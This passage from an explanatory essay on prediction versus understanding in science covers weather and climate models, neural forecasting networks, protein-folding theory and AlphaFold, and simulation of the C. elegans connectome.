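| 100 km | 9.5 | 24.6 |
| 50 km | 6.0 | 30.6 |
| 25 km | 3.8 | 34.4 |
| Infinitely small | – | 40.9 |

Even perfect measurement of everything larger than a speck would extend forecasts by less than two days. In Lorenz's model, clouds could be predicted at most about an hour ahead, storm systems a few days and the largest weather patterns a few weeks.

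The argument depends on how much energy small motions have. If wind differences grew in proportion to distance, each halving of the size of the initial errors would extend the forecast by the same amount of time, without limit. Measured winds come close to this at scales of thousands of kilometres, but below a few hundred kilometres the differences grow as the cube root of distance. Better observations can therefore extend forecasts considerably until the remaining errors are mostly at small scales, after which the gains shrink.

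### Ensembles and clouds

Forecasters responded to Lorenz with ensemble forecasts, in which they run a model many times from slightly different starting states that all fit the observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has done this since the early 1990s, and Lynch describes a version with 51 runs. If 40 of them show a storm hitting a particular coast, forecasters can put the chance at about 80%. If the runs soon diverge widely, forecasters know not to trust any of them. Like Boltzmann, they follow a distribution of states because they cannot know the exact one. With ensembles, better models and more observations, the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day per decade.

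Weather and climate models also need formulas, called parameterisations, for processes too small for their grids. A model with points 25 km apart cannot represent an individual thundercloud, but such clouds carry heat and water upwards and affect the whole atmosphere. A parameterisation estimates their combined effect from the average temperature, humidity and wind in each grid cell. Physicists can calculate how blocks of spins in a magnet interact from the rule for single spins, but nobody has derived a comparable formula for clouds, partly because clouds join into groups of many sizes, with no clear gap in size between the details and the averages.

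*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) describes two ways to rely less on such formulas. Modellers can use global grids fine enough to represent large clouds directly, which takes a lot of computing power, or place a small cloud simulation inside each cell of a coarse model. They can also train a neural network on detailed simulations and use it as the formula. *Opportunities and challenges of quantum computing for climate modelling* (2025) lists two problems with using neural networks this way. The combined model can become unstable, often because the network has learned false causal relationships. The network may also fail in conditions outside its training data, which is a serious drawback when the climate is changing.

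### Held's hierarchy of models

In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), Isaac Held argued that climate scientists were improving their simulations faster than their understanding of them. This might not matter to someone who only wanted better simulations, if modellers could test every component separately and then put them together. They could do this for the absorption of radiation in clear air, which they checked against detailed calculations and laboratory data. But they had reached little agreement about the best formulas for storm clouds, even after several large observation campaigns. Held described much of model development as tinkering, and argued that understanding would make it less random.

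Held's remedy was a hierarchy of models, in which each adds one source of complexity to a simpler one. He pointed out that biologists find such a hierarchy in nature, in bacteria, flies, mice and humans, and that they progress much faster because many laboratories study the same few species. Climate scientists have to build their simple systems and then persuade colleagues to study them. Held therefore wanted fewer simple models, each no more elaborate than its purpose required. He chose a two-layer model from 1956, which uses Charney's simplified equations, as the *E. coli* of climate science.

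*A perspective on climate model hierarchies*, by Jeevanjee, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, assessed the results 12 years later. Researchers had widely adopted two simple models of a rotating planet, one with dry air and one with water vapour added. They also used simpler models to test explanations by removing a suspected cause. For example, one explanation of why the Arctic warms faster than the rest of the planet is that melting ice exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. But a simulated ice-free planet covered entirely by ocean also warms most near its poles, so the effect does not require melting ice. This experiment does not show how much melting ice contributes on the real Earth.

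Clouds remained the largest gap. Held had called for a simple model in which clouds interact with radiation, but Jeevanjee and colleagues could not find one. They also found that simplifying a problem does not always make it easier. Models disagree about how much the Earth warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, and in one very simple set-up the estimated warming varied by a factor of two when researchers changed only the size of the simulated area.

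Cheap computing has also made it harder for the field to agree on shared models. *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies* describes how researchers now easily set up a model for each project, and even the standard dry model has split into variants. Its author welcomes this variety in forecasting, where different models help cover different uncertainties, but thinks it makes research results hard to compare.

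Comprehensive models have still had major successes, above all in predicting global warming, but their regional results are less reliable. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* reports an analysis by Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens. They point out that the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled, although every model predicted otherwise, and they suspect that the models lack some of the ways small-scale motions affect large ones. It is not yet clear whether the discrepancy will last.

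### Forecasts without the equations

Since about 2022, neural networks have competed with models based on physics. Developers train a network on decades of past weather, without giving it the equations of motion, to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. They then feed each prediction back in to forecast further into the future.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a network trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 tropical cyclones. Its three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can run ensembles of 1,000 forecasts. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's forecasts up to early September 2026 with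 the official ones of the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's errors in storm position were up to 30% smaller at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October the network correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models pointed to Louisiana.

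Human forecasters still add consistency, which officials need when deciding whether to order an evacuation. DeepMind's predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped from one run to the next, while the official track shifted steadily. A former branch chief at the center judged that the official track also settled on the right path sooner.

Meteorologists had thought that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength required a very fine grid, because the processes that drive it are concentrated around the core. DeepMind's network forecasts strength accurately from data at 28 km resolution, and Google DeepMind calls the reason "an open research question". A network can therefore predict better than the physical models while its developers fail the irrelevance test, because they cannot explain why the finer detail is unnecessary.

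Researchers have begun to investigate what such networks learn by giving them artificial weather. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Hakim and Masanam experimented on Huawei's network, Pangu-Weather. They altered the pressure in air at rest without altering the wind, the kind of mismatch that spoiled Richardson's forecast. The network brought the two into balance over about six hours, as theory predicts. Low-pressure systems in the subtropics grew into hurricanes if they were strong enough to begin with, but not if the researchers removed all the moisture. These results are good evidence that the network has learned more than a catalogue of past weather maps. Hakim and Masanam could recognise the correct responses only because meteorologists already had a theory of them.

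Pangu-Weather did worse on Lorenz's problem. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave it starting states that differed very slightly. Such differences grow very fast at first in a physical model, but they did not in the network. Someone relying on its forecasts would wrongly conclude that the atmosphere is predictable without limit. With differences as large as today's measurement errors, the network behaved much more like the physical model, so ordinary forecasts would not have revealed the fault.

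Storms stronger than any in the training data are a further difficulty. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of the network FourCastNet. They removed all hurricanes of categories 3 to 5 from one version's training data and tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest. It could not forecast them accurately. Versions trained without the strong storms of just one ocean basin still had some skill there, so the network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, so a forecaster could not have told from their average scores alone which one would fail in the most dangerous storms.

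## Protein folding: predicting the shape without explaining the process

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Most proteins work only after the chain has folded into a particular shape, called the native structure. The chain obeys the same quantum laws as any other molecule, and biologists can read its sequence of amino acids. Since 2020 they have also been able to predict most native structures accurately with AlphaFold, a neural network. As with the learned weather models, the predictions came without an explanation of the process, in this case how the chain folds.

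Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Proteins Fold?*, divide the folding problem into three questions:

- How does the sequence encode the shape?
- By what route does the chain reach that shape?
- Can anyone predict the shape from the sequence?

They regard only the question of prediction as largely solved.

### Anfinsen's experiment and the missing code

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen used chemicals to unfold ribonuclease A, a small protein. When he removed the chemicals, the protein returned to its native structure on its own, as *Mechanistic studies of the biogenesis and folding of outer membrane proteins* recounts. Anfinsen concluded that a protein's amino acid sequence contains all the information needed to determine its shape. He proposed that the native structure is the one with the lowest free energy, a quantity that depends on both the forces within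 a system and the number of arrangements available to it.

Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2026), in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, note that a large share of proteins, unlike ribonuclease, cannot refold in a test tube and clump together instead. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about a third of proteins fold at least one section while the cell is still building the chain. For these proteins, the speed at which the cell adds amino acids can affect how they fold.

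After Anfinsen, researchers looked for a folding code by replacing amino acids one at a time. Some replacements stopped a protein from folding and others hardly mattered, but the effect of each depended on its surroundings in the chain. Amino acids that avoid water tend to gather in the interior, which helps hold the structure together but does not determine it. Bustamante and colleagues report that almost seven decades of work have produced no general rules for getting from sequence to folding.

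They contrast this with RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit that pair up by simple rules. To a good approximation, the energy of a folded RNA molecule is a sum of three terms:

$$E = E_{\text{pairing}} + E_{\text{packing}} + E_{\text{coupling}}$$

The pairing term is the largest and covers the short helices and loops that form when units pair. The packing term covers how these helices and loops fit together in space. The coupling term is by far the smallest and covers how packing affects pairing. A biochemist can therefore work out the helices first and then arrange them, much as a physicist can replace blocks of spins in a magnet with single spins.

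Proteins contain standard pieces, mainly helices and flat sheets, but these pieces interact too strongly to be treated separately. Whether a stretch of protein forms a stable helix depends strongly on how the rest of the chain packs against it. Sheets are even harder to predict because they join parts of the chain that may be far apart in the sequence. Nobody has found a way to work out the pieces first and then the whole.

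### Levinthal's estimate and Zwanzig's answer

In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its native structure by trying every shape. If each of 100 links in the chain can take three positions, the chain has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them per second would take more than $10^{27}$ years, yet real proteins often fold in seconds or less. Levinthal concluded that they must follow particular pathways.

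Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, showed that a small bias is enough to remove the difficulty. In their model each of $N$ links is either correct or incorrect, and each changes independently of the others. A correct link goes wrong at a rate $k_0$, and an incorrect one becomes correct at a rate $k_1$. If there are two incorrect positions for every correct one, and an incorrect position costs extra energy $U$, the ratio of the rates is

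$$K = \frac{k_0}{k_1} = 2e^{-U/kT}$$

Here $kT$ is the typical energy of random thermal motion at temperature $T$. In the long run, each link is correct for a share $1/(1+K)$ of the time, so the whole chain is correct for a share $1/(1+K)^N$. A fully correct chain loses a link at a rate $Nk_0$. Over a long period it must reach the correct state as often as it leaves it, which makes the average wait roughly

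$$\tau \approx \frac{(1+K)^N}{Nk_0}$$

Zwanzig and colleagues took $N = 100$ and let an incorrect link correct itself a billion times per second. Their formula then gives these times:

| Energy cost of an incorrect link | Share of time a link is correct | Average time to a fully correct chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | $8 \times 10^{28}$ years |
| $1\,kT$ | 58% | 380,000 years |
| $2\,kT$ | 79% | 1 second |
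| $3\,kT$ | 91% | About a millionth of a second |

The bias matters so much because its effect multiplies over 100 links. Zwanzig and colleagues compare this with a monkey typing a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Random typing would take about $10^{40}$ keystrokes, but a few thousand are enough if the monkey cannot change letters that are already right.

The model explains how a chain can reach its structure, but not why it stays there. With an energy penalty of $2\,kT$, the chain would be fully correct only one 25-billionth of the time. Real proteins stay folded, so their parts must also hold one another in place.

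Englander and Mayne (2014), in *The nature of protein folding pathways*, doubt that each amino acid could have so strong a bias on its own, because while the chain is still loose, an amino acid is surrounded mostly by wrong partners. They argue that the chain only has to find the structure of one short section by chance. A section of 20 links has about 3.5 billion shapes, which Levinthal's imaginary protein could try in less than a thousandth of a second. The finished section can then guide the next one. Rose, in *Protein folding*, accepts both the biased search and the assembly of larger units as ways out of the paradox, so biologists cannot infer from the speed of folding which mechanism proteins use.

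### The funnel

In *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues compare Levinthal's assumption to a flat golf course with a single hole. A ball that wanders at random over flat ground will almost never fall in, but if the ground slopes towards the hole from every side, the ball will reach it from any starting point. They add that Levinthal's reasoning would also prove that crystals cannot form.

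In the funnel picture, height stands for free energy and width for the number of shapes available to the chain. As the chain forms more of the contacts found in its native structure, it moves down the funnel and has fewer shapes available. It can take many routes down.

Most chains of amino acids have no such funnel because the interactions between their parts conflict, which physicists call frustration. For example, if three magnetic spins form a triangle and each pair has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions, at most two of the three pairs can do so at once. In a random chain, bringing together two amino acids that attract each other usually also brings together neighbours that do not. The energy landscape then has many deep valleys and no broad slope towards any one of them. Bryngelson and colleagues cite experiments in which such chains usually settled into several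 structures. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* attributes the reliable folding of natural proteins to evolution, which has selected sequences with few of these conflicts.

Like Boltzmann's account of gases, this explanation describes a large collection of states instead of one trajectory. But a gas spreads out because nearly all its arrangements lead that way, whereas a protein folds reliably because its sequence is highly unusual. The funnel also helps with the irrelevance test, since many different sequences can have funnels that lead to the same structure.

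The funnel picture rules out very little. Englander and Mayne point out that one can draw a funnel for any protein, even one that always folds by a single route. Bryngelson and colleagues themselves say that a protein can fold by one pathway or many, depending on the details of the landscape. Knowing only that a protein has a funnel is therefore not enough to predict which part of the protein will fold first.

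### Foldons and the evidence for ordered steps

Walter Englander's group proposed that proteins fold in units of roughly 20 to 30 amino acids, which they called foldons. Each foldon forms as a whole, and those already in place stabilise the next. The evidence comes mainly from hydrogen exchange, which works as follows:

1. Researchers unfold a protein and replace the exchangeable hydrogen atoms along its backbone with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen.
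2. They let it start folding and, after a chosen delay, expose it briefly to conditions in which deuterium on unfolded parts swaps back to ordinary hydrogen. Folded parts keep their deuterium.
3. They cut the protein into fragments and weigh them. The heavier fragments come from parts that had already folded.
4. They repeat the experiment with different delays.

Ribonuclease H, a protein of 155 amino acids, folded in four steps. One helix and one strand formed first, then a neighbouring helix and strand, then two more helices, and finally the two ends of the chain. More than 95% of the molecules folded in this order. A larger protein of 370 amino acids first collapsed into a loose ball and took about seven seconds to form its first section that resembled its final shape. *Tracing a protein's folding pathway over evolutionary time using ancestral sequence reconstruction* reports that the main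 half-folded form of ribonuclease H has persisted through three billion years of evolution.

Earlier hydrogen-exchange experiments had seemed to show molecules of another protein, cytochrome c, folding in different orders. Englander and Mayne trace this to proteins sticking together at high concentrations and to a 50-millisecond exposure, which was long enough for folded parts to open again. At far lower concentrations and with a 10-millisecond exposure, all the molecules formed the same two helices first. Another protein appeared to have four parallel routes, but researchers could remove the extra ones by changing amino acids that sometimes get stuck in the wrong position, so the molecules had apparently all followed one route, with some delayed along the way.

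Foldons would also explain why biologists have found no folding code for single amino acids, since they would have been studying the wrong unit. They would also explain why many proteins still fold to the same structure after researchers join the two ends of the chain and cut it open elsewhere, if the cut leaves the foldons intact.

The dispute remains open partly because researchers have applied the method to only a few proteins. The method also measures large populations of molecules, which are hard to synchronize, so Bustamante and colleagues think that an apparent intermediate could be a shift in the mix of unfolded shapes. Weighing the fragments weakens this objection because it separates folded from unfolded populations at each moment, but it does not follow any single molecule from start to finish.

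Experimenters can follow a single protein molecule by holding it between two beads in laser traps and measuring the force on it. With calmodulin, they saw the protein jump between several partly folded states and a misfolded one. But the force does not directly show which parts have folded, and Bustamante and colleagues say biologists still need a general way to identify these brief states.

The two pictures may describe different stages. Englander and Mayne suggest that each foldon forms through a disordered search with many routes, while the foldons assemble in a set order. In *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction*, Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026) agree that the pictures are compatible, but add that neither lets anyone predict the folding route from the sequence.

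### Watching every atom

In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research simulated every atom of 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids each, on a supercomputer built for the purpose. They gave the program formulas for the forces between atoms but not the final structures. The simulations covered about a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a second of each protein's motion, which took tens to hundreds of billions of steps. The proteins repeatedly folded to the structures known from experiments and unfolded again.

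This was strong evidence that ordinary physics, even with approximate forces, is enough to fold a small protein. The result was uncertain beforehand, because modest errors in the forces could favour the wrong structure. McKenzie puts the energy that holds a typical protein in its native structure at about 40 kilojoules per mole, or roughly $16\,kT$ for the entire chain. As with the air flows in Richardson's forecast, this net effect is small compared with the contributions that produce it.

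After the simulations, researchers still disagreed about whether a protein folds by one route or several. Lindorff-Larsen's team found that most of their proteins had one dominant route, on which the parts most likely to form in the unfolded chain appeared first. But *Dissecting Multiple Pathways in the Relaxation Dynamics of Helix &lt;==&gt; Coil Transitions* cites other analyses of all-atom simulations that found several routes in small proteins. It also notes that no two trajectories are identical in atomic detail, so whether two count as the same route depends on which differences researchers ignore. *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations* describes results from all-atom simulations as largely consistent with a rugged funnel, but acknowledges that many different mechanisms are possible within one.

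Researchers learned more once they had a good coarse variable. In 2013 Robert Best, Gerhard Hummer and William Eaton analysed the trajectories from D. E. Shaw Research using $Q$, the share of the native structure's contacts that the chain has already made. Like pressure in a gas, $Q$ does not appear in the laws that govern the atoms' motion. In every protein that had to cross an energy barrier, $Q$ identified the point at which the protein was equally likely to fold or unfold. Contacts absent from the native structure mattered little in all but one of the proteins, which is evidence for the low frustration that the funnel theorists had predicted.

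The 12 proteins are also not representative of the rest. Bustamante and colleagues note that researchers have chosen, or even engineered, small proteins that fold extremely fast for their simulations. Larger proteins can take seconds or minutes to fold, thousands of times longer than the longest of these runs. Even if simulating one were practical, researchers would still have to understand the result the computer gave them, the problem Hoffmann and Malrieu described in chemistry.

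### What AlphaFold learned from

AlphaFold, developed at Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating how it folds. Its developers trained it on experimentally determined structures, a collection that now holds nearly 250,000. To make a prediction, the network also uses the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. For example, if a positively charged amino acid attracts a negatively charged one and a mutation reverses the first charge, a later mutation may reverse the second. Positions that tend to change together across species are therefore likely to be close together in space, even if they are far apart in the chain.

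In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Each prediction gets a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the true structure. For proteins with no known structure to copy from, the average score rose from 52.9 to 65.7 over two contests as deep learning spread. The second version of AlphaFold then averaged 85.1 in 2020. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it.

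AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape partly from the sequences of related proteins. Anfinsen's ribonuclease folded without this information, as any protein chain does. Bustamante and colleagues believe that the folding code is present in the evolutionary patterns across these sequences, but that biologists cannot yet read it. Biologists cannot learn from the network why only some sequences fold, or at which point a disease-causing mutation makes folding go wrong.

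### Do structure predictors contain the physics of folding?

Many prediction programs improve a structure step by step, and those steps might resemble real folding. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested this on 170 proteins whose folding had been studied experimentally. They altered seven programs to record their intermediate structures and obtained the equivalent data for AlphaFold 2 from DeepMind.

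First they asked whether the steps revealed a protein's folding type. Of the 170 proteins, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through intermediates. The table shows how often each method would correctly rank a random pair of proteins, one of each type. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Length of the chain alone | 74% |
| RoseTTAFold | 67% |
| EVfold | 66% |
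| trRosetta | 63% |
| DMPfold | 62% |
| SAINT2 | 61% |
| RaptorX | 60% |
| Rosetta | 56% |

Outeiral and colleagues could not calculate this score for AlphaFold 2 because they had only one trajectory per protein. AlphaFold 2 classified 61% of the proteins correctly, with the two types weighted equally, compared with 66% for chain length. All seven programs in the table beat guessing, so they had captured something about folding, but chain length alone was a better predictor.

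Chain length also predicted folding speed better than any program did, and some programs' predictions were even correlated with folding speed in the wrong direction. The third test used 11 proteins whose intermediates are known from hydrogen exchange. Only EVfold identified the contacts in these intermediates better than chance. It finds contacts with a relative of the Ising model instead of a deep network. Even for the best programs, including AlphaFold, about a third of the intermediate structures had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways.

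These results show that the programs' steps are a poor guide to folding. The networks may still contain some physics, because a program can use a correct energy function and search in an unnatural order. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function. They gave it a single sequence, without the related sequences it normally uses, and a candidate structure that could be nearly right or badly wrong. Ranking the candidates by AlphaFold's confidence in its output closely matched ranking them by accuracy. They proposed that the related sequences lead the network to roughly the right shape, which the learned energy function then refines.

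Both findings can be correct. Outeiral and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may represent the energy landscape well near its lowest point while missing the valleys elsewhere. A network can identify a good finished structure without having learned about half-folded ones, which are almost absent from its training data. Roney and Ovchinnikov's experiment also does not show whether the network estimates something like energy or has learned what real proteins usually look like. Either would produce good rankings for ordinary proteins, so a stricter test would need sequences or structures unlike those evolution has produced.

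### Generating the shapes in between

Microsoft researchers have since trained a network, BioEmu (2025), on simulations and stability measurements as well as known structures. It generates a sample of the shapes a protein takes at equilibrium, in roughly the right proportions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, put its free-energy error at about one kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of this size changes the estimated ratio of folded to unfolded molecules by a factor of about five. BioEmu shows which shapes are common, but not the order in which a folding chain passes through them.

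Zhang and colleagues presented their own network, FoldScape, in November 2026. A user supplies a sequence and a value of $Q$, for example 0.4, and the network generates shapes in which the chain has made about 40% of its native contacts. They trained it on about a million shapes of 10,000 proteins. In a comparison on 20 proteins, its output typically covered 72% of the range of $Q$, while repeated runs of AlphaFold 3 covered 5%.

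Coverage measures how varied the shapes are, and a network could score well with shapes that no real protein passes through. The training data make this a serious concern. Some came from simplified simulations built to favor the protein's native contacts. These simulations assume a smooth funnel, so they cannot test whether real proteins have one. Other data came from simulations that pull a protein apart by its ends, many thousands of times faster than experimenters do. The shapes along that route may not match those of a protein folding freely.

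Developers have little to train on besides finished structures. Wells and colleagues searched the literature for experimentally determined three-dimensional structures of folding intermediates and found six studies, each covering two to four stages of a single protein. They also tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins that were still growing, and it predicted the intermediate structures poorly. Griffié and colleagues consider shared data on folding routes as important for future progress as the archive of finished structures was for AlphaFold.

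### Solved in outline, or unsolved?

Some researchers think the question of how proteins reach their folded shape is already largely answered. McKenzie cites Nassar and colleagues, who argue that statistical mechanics has explained, at least qualitatively, how proteins fold so quickly and reliably. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, also treat the paradox as solved. Bustamante and colleagues, however, call folding "a central unsolved problem in biology".

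Simple models provide good evidence for the optimists' view. One, by Ken Dill, reduces the 20 amino acids to two kinds, water-avoiding and not, and places the chain on a grid. As the attraction between water-avoiding units grows, the chain suddenly collapses into a few compact shapes with those units in the middle. Many changes to the sequence barely alter the result, as in real proteins. A model this crude can reproduce the general behaviour of proteins only if most chemical details do not affect that behaviour.

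In another model, which resembles Ising's, each amino acid is either in its native position or not, and two of them attract each other only if the whole stretch of chain between them is also native. McKenzie reports that the model predicted the folding rates of 22 proteins and intermediates in four that are known to have them. But the native structure is an input to the model, so it explains how a known structure forms but not why the sequence leads to that structure.

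The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Nassar's side can explain why proteins in general fold fast, why they tolerate mutations and why large ones tend to fold slowly. Bustamante and colleagues want rules that work for a particular sequence and still hold when that sequence changes, which is close to Woodward's standard of answering what-if questions. By that standard, they are right that the problem is open. When a change to one amino acid in a protein causes disease, biologists often cannot work out from the sequence which step of folding the change disrupts.

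## The worm C. elegans: forty years with a wiring diagram

AlphaFold can predict the folded shapes of most proteins, but biologists still cannot work out the steps by which a protein folds from its sequence. Neuroscientists have faced a similar gap between structure and process since 1986, when John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome of any animal, a nearly complete map of the nervous system of the millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each one in every individual. Even so, nobody has built a simulation from the map that behaves like a real worm.

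### What the map contains and omits

Brenner's group cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and followed each neuron from slice to slice. Their map shows about 7,000 connections between neurons. Some are chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another. Others are gap junctions, channels that carry electric current directly between two cells.

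The map combines parts of five worms, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk points out. It also left a major gap in the wiring of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, some researchers filled this gap by assuming, without justification, that a few neurons were representative of others.

Even a perfect map of this kind would omit much of what determines how the worm behaves:

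- Sign: a synapse can excite the next neuron or inhibit it. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one substance, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases another.
- Strength: modellers usually assume that bigger synapses are stronger, as *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* does.
- Electrical behaviour: Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013), in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*, note that experimenters had never observed the usual sodium-driven spikes in worm neurons, so standard models of neurons do not seem to fit them.
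- Signals outside synapses: neurons also release neuropeptides, small chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells.
- Internal state: Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that the activity of some neurons relates to behaviour differently when the worm's state changes.

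Researchers have since filled in some of this. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) mapped which neurons could signal to each other with neuropeptides, and showed that the average neuron has more of these links than synaptic ones. The signs of the connections have taken longer. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues, 2026), published 40 years after the map, is the first analysis of the worm's small wiring patterns to distinguish excitation from inhibition.

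The map was still useful from the start. A worm moves backward when touched on the head and forward when touched on the tail. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie used the wiring diagram and earlier experiments to predict which neurons control each response. He then destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the worms' behaviour confirmed the predictions.

Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* reports a later argument over how much the map had achieved. The neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm, replied that her group consults the wiring diagram for every experiment to generate hypotheses. Chalfie's work is consistent with both views, since the wiring showed which cells to test but only the laser experiments showed what those cells did.

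### One circuit, several behaviours

Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in *From the Connectome to Brain Function* (2013) that a fixed set of connections can produce several patterns of activity. Marder's own research on crabs and lobsters gives an example. These animals have a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach. One circuit in the cluster squeezes the exit to the intestine, and another moves a set of teeth that grind food. Marder and others found that substances called neuromodulators can make a neuron leave one circuit and join the other by changing the rhythm at which it fires, while the wiring stays the same.

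Without the strength and timing of the connections, Bargmann and Marder concluded, nobody could get from "the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons". Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, quote this remark, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose two neurons inhibit each other with strength $w$, and each would have activity 1 if left alone. Their activities $x$ and $y$ change according to

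$$\dot{x} = -x + \max(0,\, 1 - wy), \qquad \dot{y} = -y + \max(0,\, 1 - wx)$$

While both neurons are active, the difference between them changes at the rate $(w-1)(x-y)$. If $w$ is 0.5, any difference shrinks and both settle at about 0.67. If $w$ is 2, even the smallest difference grows until one neuron is at 1 and the other is silent. If activity also makes a neuron less responsive, the two can alternate. A wiring diagram would look the same in all three cases, even if it showed whether each connection excites or inhibits.

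### Attempts to simulate the worm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Later in the decade, teams in Oregon and Japan announced plans for more ambitious simulations but did not carry them out. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control movement, and their virtual worm reacted to a poke on the head. The group did not know the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react like a real one.

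OpenWorm began in January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, assembled volunteers who combined the wiring with models of the worm's muscles and the physics of its movement. At about the same time, David Dalrymple started Nemaload at MIT. OpenWorm relied largely on data from dead worms, but Dalrymple planned to use light to control neurons in living ones, disturbing them many thousands of times and recording the effects. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk.

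Both projects lacked measurements. For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, which they could do for about three neurons at once. They also couldn't infer these properties from the worm's behaviour because, as Haspel and colleagues explain, many different combinations of them can produce the same behaviour. The Hiroshima group's values could therefore have been wrong even though the virtual worm moved correctly.

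By 2021 researchers could record most of the worm's brain at once and use a colour code to identify the neurons. When Eviatar Yemini and colleagues compared such recordings with the connectome, they found no correlation between the two. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes the finding as very controversial at the time, though another team replicated it a year later. Recordings of spontaneous activity show only which neurons are active together, so researchers had to stimulate neurons to find out which ones affect which.

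### The signal propagation atlas

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this for most of the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons contained two proteins. One activates the neuron when light hits it, and the other glows more brightly when calcium rises, which happens when a neuron is active. They held each worm still and shone light on one neuron for up to half a second while filming the others. After 30 seconds they moved on to another neuron.

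They repeated this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough for them to call the pair functionally connected. Their standard was strict, and many other pairs responded too variably to classify either way.

Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between them grew. However, a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the responses the wiring should produce when signals can travel along every route. They took the connection strengths from the connectome and estimated the connections' signs from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones,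 but the predicted sizes were so inaccurate that guessing the average response for every pair would have done better. When they adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding any connections, the match improved but was still poor.

Neuropeptides accounted for part of the mismatch. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, so the wiring model predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three other types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides. The responses were weaker or absent, which is strong evidence that neuropeptides carried the signals. The three types also have receptors for RID's peptides. The researchers found 53 more pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not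 in the mutants, and the signals between them travelled about as fast as other signals.

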